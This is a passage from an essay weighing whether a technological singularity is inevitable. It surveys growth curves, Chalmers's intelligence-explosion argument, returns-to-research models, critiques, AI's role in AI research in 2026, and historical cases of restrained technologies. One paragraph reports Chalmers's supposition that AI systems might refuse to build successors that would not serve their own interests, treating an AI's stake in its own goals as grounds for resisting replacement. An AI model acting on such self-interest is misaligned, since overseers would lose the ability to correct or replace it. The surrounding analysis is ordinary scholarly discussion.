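Kurzweil's longest curve uses milestones, from the first cells and the Cambrian explosion to printing and the computer. He plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line leading to the present. Critics objected that he had picked events to fit the line, so he repeated the exercise in *The Singularity Is Near* with other people's lists and found the same pattern.

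Using other people's lists removes Kurzweil's own bias, but not the bias they all share towards recent events, which we remember in more detail. Someone listing turning points will probably separate the telephone, the computer and the internet, which all appeared within about a century, but may cover a million years with "stone tools". The graph also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The gap between two consecutive milestones can't be longer than the time from the earlier one to now, so the points can't scatter freely. Almost any list that gets thinner towards the distant past will produce something like Kurzweil's line.

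Modis compiled one of these lists himself from thirteen sources, according to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. He fitted an S-curve to it and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he argues that exponential growth would have brought great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033.

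But Modis chooses his milestones too. Somebody else might count the smartphone, or the neural networks that transformed image recognition in 2012. He has also been unreliable at spotting ceilings. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its limit at 72% of Americans, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would rise from 18% to about 33% over ten years. More than 90% of Americans and roughly three-quarters of all people are now online. He did expect poor countries to catch up eventually, but his error shows that it is easy to mistake a pause in growth for a ceiling.

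Kurzweil and Modis have drawn opposite conclusions from overlapping lists. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a twenty-year-old essay that Kevin Kelly has reposted, suggests that their disagreement may never be settled because a singularity will always look imminent, even if the real turning point has already passed.

### AI's own growth curves

Measurements of AI are much more reliable than guesses about the Stone Age, but they cover only a few years. The most quoted come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated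 in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time in this way, but so would a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024, and later estimates are no shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), gives roughly four months.

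These differences matter for forecasts. It takes about seven doublings to get from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, which is roughly a year's work for one person. A model would reach that horizon in late 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, but not until late 2029 if each took 196 days.

The newest models also exceed the range that METR can measure reliably. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March it corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves look alike at first and separate later, so METR has lost precision at the end of the curve, where it would be most useful for telling them apart.

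Even an infinite time horizon would not be a singularity. A model would have an infinite time horizon if it succeeded at least half the time on tasks of every length, but its abilities would still be finite and it might fail half the time. The infinity would come from the choice of scale, much like the infinity at the edge of Verdon's black hole.

By contrast, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line since April 2024. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, at around 15 points a year. The best model scored 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra).

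Epoch's straight line doesn't contradict METR's exponential. Epoch's points have no natural unit, unlike people and dollars, which we can add up. Its statistical model is built so that a fixed gain in points multiplies a system's odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor, which makes a straight line in points exponential growth in odds. METR's curve would also become roughly straight if we plotted the logarithm of the horizon. We can therefore learn little about AI from the shape of a curve until we know why its scale matters.

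METR's series is roughly exponential, with a doubling time that has shortened at least once, and Epoch's is roughly linear with one bend. Neither is known to be heading for a finite-time singularity or a ceiling. The two series also don't show whether people or AI are making the improvements, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. AI companies' estimates of how much of their research AI now does are more relevant.

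### Forecasts of AGI

Informed forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, though they should roughly agree if a visible curve fixed the date. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records. Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel gave that a median chance of 80%. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since the institute uses a demanding one under which AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

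Forecasts have also changed considerably. In 2022, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues found that the typical AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. When they repeated the survey in late 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date had moved thirteen years closer, to 2047. Based on recent test results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its own median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Others expect a delay, including the philosopher Toby Ord, who predicts that progress will slow appreciably from 2027.

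The AI curves record what companies achieved while spending more each year on chips, electricity and researchers, so a forecaster who extends the curves has to assume that this spending will keep rising. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate a comet's path from a law of gravity that doesn't depend on their plans. They might still disagree about when the comet will return, and nobody could hurry it, so wide disagreement about the date of the singularity doesn't prove that people can change it.

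## The argument from AI that improves AI

The usual explanation for what would push future growth towards a singularity, which historical curves don't provide, is AI that designs better AI. Good gave this idea its standard form in 1965, but he had already sketched it in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962). He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that spending many times as much would probably produce the equivalent of a human baby, and that a few per cent more would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

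This sketch has a gap, because being highly intelligent does not guarantee being able to design something equally intelligent. Newton could not have designed another Newton, and a machine that only matched its designers would at first be no better than they were at designing intelligent machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* closes this gap by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at everything, including design.

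The 1965 article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good later changed his mind. In "Our Final Invention" (2013), the writer James Barrat quotes a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". By then Good also thought that people could not prevent a takeover by machines, a belief he based on international competition rather than on the intelligence explosion itself.

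### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will build AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. Within decades of AI there will be AI+, absent defeaters.
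3. Within decades of AI+ there will be AI++, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive within a few centuries, absent defeaters.

Chalmers offers two reasons to think that people can build AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to manage it faster. Neither reason is a proof, because someone who thinks that non-physical processes steer the brain can reject the first, and evolution may have needed a great deal of luck. We can't judge how much, because only creatures on a planet where intelligence evolved can ask the question. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

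The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers points out that having babies creates human-level intelligence, but having better sex does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation might not lead to AI+ either, since a more accurate simulation would only be more like the original brain. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this part of the argument looks stronger than it did in 2010.

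To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers repeats Good's step many times. He assumes that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even infinitely many generations would add only about 21% in total.

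He defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the gap in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

All this assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers admits that on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, the same progress might not look like an explosion. He therefore restates the argument without relying on intelligence. This version requires an ability that helps machines build successors with more of it, and other abilities we care about must rise along with it. Programming might meet the first condition but not the second, because machines could become ever better programmers without becoming much better at, for example, making peace.

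Machines could also speed up research without becoming any cleverer. Suppose that chips double in speed after every two years of design work, and that machines running on those chips take over the work. Each doubling would make the designers think twice as fast, so the next would take half as long, and speed would become infinite after four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument like this in 1985. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

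### Defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two kinds:

- Situational: disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of energy, money or other resources.
- Motivational: disinclination, when people or machines don't want to build the next system, and active prevention, when somebody stops them by legal, financial or military means.

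He does not count every possible obstacle to a singularity as a defeater, since that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. Diminishing returns, for instance, are not a defeater. They would show that the machines lacked the capacity in the first place, which would make one of his premises false.

The best-known argument for a singularity is therefore conditional. In a reply to Chalmers, Prinz (2013) describes superintelligence on this account as "likely, but not quite inevitable". Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind to occur, though he finds it far from obvious that any will. An accelerationist can't use his argument to show that a ban on superintelligence would fail, because Chalmers assumes from the start that no ban prevents it. Like Bostrom's completion conjecture, the argument supports the eventual arrival of superintelligence only if work on AI continues.

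Chalmers gives separate reasons to doubt that prevention would last. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. This is the argument from competition, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses here.

Chalmers also considers the reply that a single AI+ might make a singularity inevitable if it badly wanted to create greater machines. He thinks this may well be right if it were the first AI+, but if other AI+ systems came first, they might restrain it. Machines might also refuse to build successors, either because people designed them to refuse or because they saw that a successor would not serve their interests. An AI that cared about its own goals would have the same reason as people to fear a cleverer AI with different goals.

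### Returns to research

Economists replace the proportionality thesis with a number that they can try to measure. Suppose AI does all the research into AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the total amount of research so far. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of *R*:

*A* ∝ *R*ʳ

To double *A*, the AI researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But twice as efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do the work twice as fast. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

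2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 0.8, this factor is about 1.19, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If *r* is 1.2, it is about 0.89, and each doubling takes 11% less time. The times then add up to about nine times the first doubling, after which the model gives infinity. (In the general growth equation, *p* is 2 − 1/*r*.) Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to improve a thousandfold | Time to infinity |
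|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 512 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |

The table shows a gradual change as *r* rises, although writers on the subject often treat *r* = 1 as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. Software that improved a thousandfold in twelve years would still transform the industry. At *r* = 0.5, the loop would hardly matter.

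Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide, and Ho and Whitfill consider the data on research effort and results too poor to trust. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses values from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60% chance that AI, once it can do all the research, would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. The model also requires an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden based this on interviews in which they asked people to guess the size of possible improvements, and they call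 the result especially speculative.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a simpler method. When progress is steady, *r* equals the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1, but other estimates of software progress differ. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of initial training improves 2.5 times a year for the largest models, while Anson Ho estimates ten times a year for the whole process of making a model. If research effort triples each year, *r* would be about 0.8 on Gundlach's figure and 2.1 on Ho's.

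### The dispute over computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, which the simple model leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might have to wait a very long time to test their ideas.

Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. The wait for both would shorten as the software improved.

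How much AI can speed up AI research depends on how big the experiments have to be. If a small test shows what will work in a large model, researchers can run more and more tests on the same chips. If they have to test ideas at nearly full size, experiments become more expensive with each new generation of models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of chips and researchers to try to measure how easily AI companies can replace chips with researchers. They got opposite answers under the two assumptions, and Cunningham and colleagues judge the evidence inconclusive.

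Gundlach's group found another reason why chips may matter. Software improvements have helped large models much more than small ones, so a company that stopped buying chips might discover algorithms that it lacked the chips to use. However, companies may have found this kind of improvement because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them. A company that expected no more chips might look for algorithms that suit the ones it has.

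A bottleneck can also lie inside the software. Suppose that half the computation used to train a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. If AI cuts the first half to a hundredth of its size, the total falls from 100 to 50.5, so the whole system becomes less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model. Some of the easily checked tasks also leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

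Extra researchers can't always work at the same time, either. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand researchers will finish the series no sooner than one researcher would. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report for Epoch AI in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after machines have taken over research.

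Data might run short as well. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress attributed to better algorithms came from better data. Filtering a collection of text more carefully brings a gain only once. But AI might learn to produce the practice tasks that later models learn from, and then data would become part of the self-improvement loop.

### Physical limits and Verdon's S-curve

No computer can follow the model to infinity. On fixed chips, improvement stops once the software is as efficient as possible. Better chips would allow further improvement, but they have physical limits too. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Today's chips use far more energy than this, so they can still improve a lot, but not without limit. Signals inside a computer also can't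 travel faster than light, which limits how quickly its parts can work together.

A ceiling may do little to slow progress toward it. In the example with *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling time of six months, software that could improve at most a millionfold would reach that limit after about 4.1 years. The model without a ceiling reaches infinity only about five months later. Physical limits therefore rule out a finite-time singularity, but not Good's intelligence explosion.

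Verdon expects an S-curve instead of overnight self-improvement, with a shortage of electricity holding progress back until better chips arrive. That shortage would slow anyone who wanted to run more chips, but a software explosion would take place on chips that already have power. Verdon's objection therefore works only if research needs ever more computing power, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If he is right, the date of any singularity depends on how soon people build power stations and invent better chips, and both depend on investment and permits.

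### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The version he criticizes holds that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks that a claim this strong needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied any.

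One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Riley Harris, who has summarised the paper, gives the example of Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at about the same rate only because the industry spent far more on research.

This fall in productivity doesn't by itself show that a runaway is impossible. If the rate of improvement stayed the same while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the result, and *r* was about 5. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can accelerate even when each further improvement takes more work, as long as the capacity for work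 grows faster. The history of chips contains no runaway, because chips did not design their successors, and the estimates of *r* for AI software are much lower. One commenter who defends the paper agrees that diminishing returns are not decisive and presents them as one of several reasons for doubt.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Part of the chess result comes from the rating scale, because a linear gain in points, as on Epoch's index, means exponential growth in the odds of success. The objection is stronger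 for weather forecasting, where accuracy isn't measured on such a scale.

His reply to Chalmers is more persuasive. The comparison with Turing shows at most that a little extra ability made a large difference once, whereas an explosion requires this at every step. Also, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design the computer. Chalmers might answer that the pattern needs to hold only for one type of machine and for perhaps a hundred steps, but the Turing example doesn't establish that either.

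Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that chip capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, so cleverer designers would speed up the doublings. But that effort had grown enormously. Elsewhere, Bostrom describes what an intelligence explosion would look like without giving evidence that one will happen.

In the discussion under Harris's summary, critics complain that Thorstad refutes only the most extreme version. One of them would call it a singularity if the world economy grew more than tenfold in ten years, or about 26% a year. Standard growth models allow this despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most work and so restarts the feedback loop that growing populations once drove. The paper's defender, who defines a singularity differently, replies that economic growth is a separate subject.

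Another critic argues that people are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something more intelligent than themselves, and that machines already far surpass us at chess and Go. This is a reason to expect that machines could become much more intelligent than people, but it doesn't show how quickly that could happen. A third critic questions Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck could hold up progress, because a company that runs short of data can use more computing power to generate it or look for algorithms that need less of it.

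The claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable depends on the proportionality thesis, or a high enough *r*, holding for many generations of machines that do not yet exist. Thorstad's objections make certainty about this unreasonable, though they don't show that an explosion won't happen, and he doesn't claim they do.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even rapid progress in the laboratory would transform the world suddenly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to spread over decades, because the time needed to turn new methods into useful products, for people to learn to use them, and for firms and laws to adapt would each limit the pace.

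Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electric power. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be even slower in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They also warn against judging an AI's usefulness by tests, since one that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job.

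Recent evidence about ordinary firms supports them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

But an intelligence explosion requires only a few companies to use AI, and AI companies adopt their own products quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Software that trains AI also doesn't need a professional licence, as a doctor does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow abilities could improve rapidly while the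 rest of the economy changed little.

Slow adoption could still hold back the loop by limiting its funding. If AI research needs ever more chips, investors may stop paying for them when hospitals, factories and law firms take forty years to buy AI products.

### AI's part in AI research in 2026

A company can use AI for most of its research without starting runaway improvement. Under the stricter test in *From Grind to Grasp*, each system must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue from one system to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loop may run through an organisation of people, AI agents and automatic tests rather than one program rewriting itself. Nearly all the figures from 2026 measure how much AI takes part in research, which is weaker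 evidence of runaway improvement.

Many of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the AI it is measuring. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In an Anthropic survey, technical staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

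Anthropic has also compared AI with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Leading models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimisation problems, but the models still fail most of the complex debugging problems that AI companies set them.

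In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings may have the same blind spots as the system being rated. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Even if the ratings are right, a 26% share would not be expected to produce one, because if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster.

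In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues describe a test they ran outside the AI companies. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the result suggests that agents are better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which conclusions the experiments support.

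Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so a 4.5-point gain must double research effort to keep progress from slowing. Each point must therefore add roughly 15% more research.

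The actual gain per point appears to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has added 9%, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and if the true gain is twofold, each point has added only 4%.

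Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is a rough calculation, and changing one input could reverse the result. If Ho is right that software improves tenfold a year, and research effort only triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below their upper estimate of 9%. However, engineering is only part of research, so making engineers four times as productive would less than quadruple total research. Recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did, so the gain per point seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration but could soon start to.

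Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better software, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI could build its own successor without human help. Such an AI could still fail to produce an intelligence explosion if each successor were only slightly better than the last and took longer to build.

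Clark also co-wrote a paper, published in September 2026, whose more than twenty authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper reports that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028. That again depends on continued spending on computing power, but local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

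## Technologies that were refused, delayed or redirected

Arguments that the singularity is inevitable often rest on a broader belief that people always build a technology once it is possible and useful. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, disputes this belief. Grace points out that people build very few of the things they could. Nobody makes a machine that spreads caviar on roads, for example, because nobody wants one. The belief covers only useful technologies, but Grace thinks an AI that would probably kill its makers is at least as useless as the caviar machine. Somebody might build such an AI by mistake, but there would be no economic incentive to build it.

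Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over concerns about safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, fracking and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody tried hard to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace guesses that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

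### The AI Impacts cases

Her colleagues have looked for examples more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. It excludes inventions that people dropped because they didn't work or would have hurt their makers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that have been investigated, all by Jeffrey Heninger: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. It lists a dozen or so others, from airships to human genetic engineering, only as plausible cases.

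One form of geoengineering would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates its benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. For years most scientists also avoided writing about it. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

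In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks regulators are cautious partly because people blame them for a treatment that does harm, but not for a good one that arrives late.

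These sums are what society might have gained. A country that paid for geoengineering would also cool everyone else's territory, and Pfizer might have earned little more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the main reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation.

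### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shelved the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

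The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US government turned the agreement into detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

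The work was potentially very valuable. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and it went on sale in 1982. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In 1977, however, a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene broke the later rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before officials had certified it.

The pause in some genetic engineering research is evidence that the technology's timing wasn't fixed, though the delay lasted only months. It is also mild evidence that the outcome wasn't fixed, because the field adopted safer methods than it might have otherwise. It can't show that anyone could have prevented genetic engineering, since Berg and his colleagues never meant to give it up.

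### Human cloning and gene editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Many people expected a cloned human baby to follow. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against all human cloning. The United States has never passed a federal ban. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian UFO religion, claimed to have produced a cloned girl but never offered proof. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys. More than 29 years after the announcement of Dolly's birth, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

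The refusal to create children from gene-edited embryos broke down much sooner. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing DNA, dates from 2012. Three years later, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use it for pregnancies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from his experiment was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

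Scientists in other countries condemned He instead of racing to catch up with him. Grace finds it striking that many countries have held back from human genetic modification without explicitly coordinating, although she thinks modification would make them more competitive. The restraint may not last. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing can be made safe.

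Human cloning is good evidence that people can prevent a technology from arriving, at least for a generation. The evidence from gene editing depends on what counts as arrival. The refusal failed within six years if one edited baby is enough, but it has held so far if arrival means a service that parents can buy.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Nearly 190 countries have joined it, but it has no inspectors.

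The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Iraq and South Africa also ran secret programmes in the 1980s.

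Verdon predicts the same sort of cheating if America and China agree to pause AI, and this case supports him. The Soviet Union carried on for nearly twenty years without being caught. But the cheating did not restart the race. When Britain and the United States found out, they pressured Moscow and did not rebuild their own arsenals. The Soviet Union seems to have gained very little from its enormous effort, and could not even use the weapons as a threat while it kept them secret.

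The treaty therefore failed to prevent biological weapons. It is better evidence that the outcome was not fixed, because these weapons could have become a normal part of every large army, and today no government admits to having any.

### Nuclear power

Countries have differed widely in how far they refused nuclear power, and refusing it has been expensive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four countries. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum. Germany started no new reactors after 1982, decided to close its remaining reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and shut the last in April 2023. By one estimate, closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs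 and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

The United States restricted nuclear power but never rejected it outright. Local protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and regulators later kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, only two American reactors begun after 1978 had been completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and one of those was still being brought into service. AI Impacts estimates that with better rules, switching a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and about 20,000 lives.

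Some of this stagnation had commercial causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so power companies cancelled plants they no longer needed. But France reacted to the same crisis by building reactors, and it now gets about 70% of its electricity from them.

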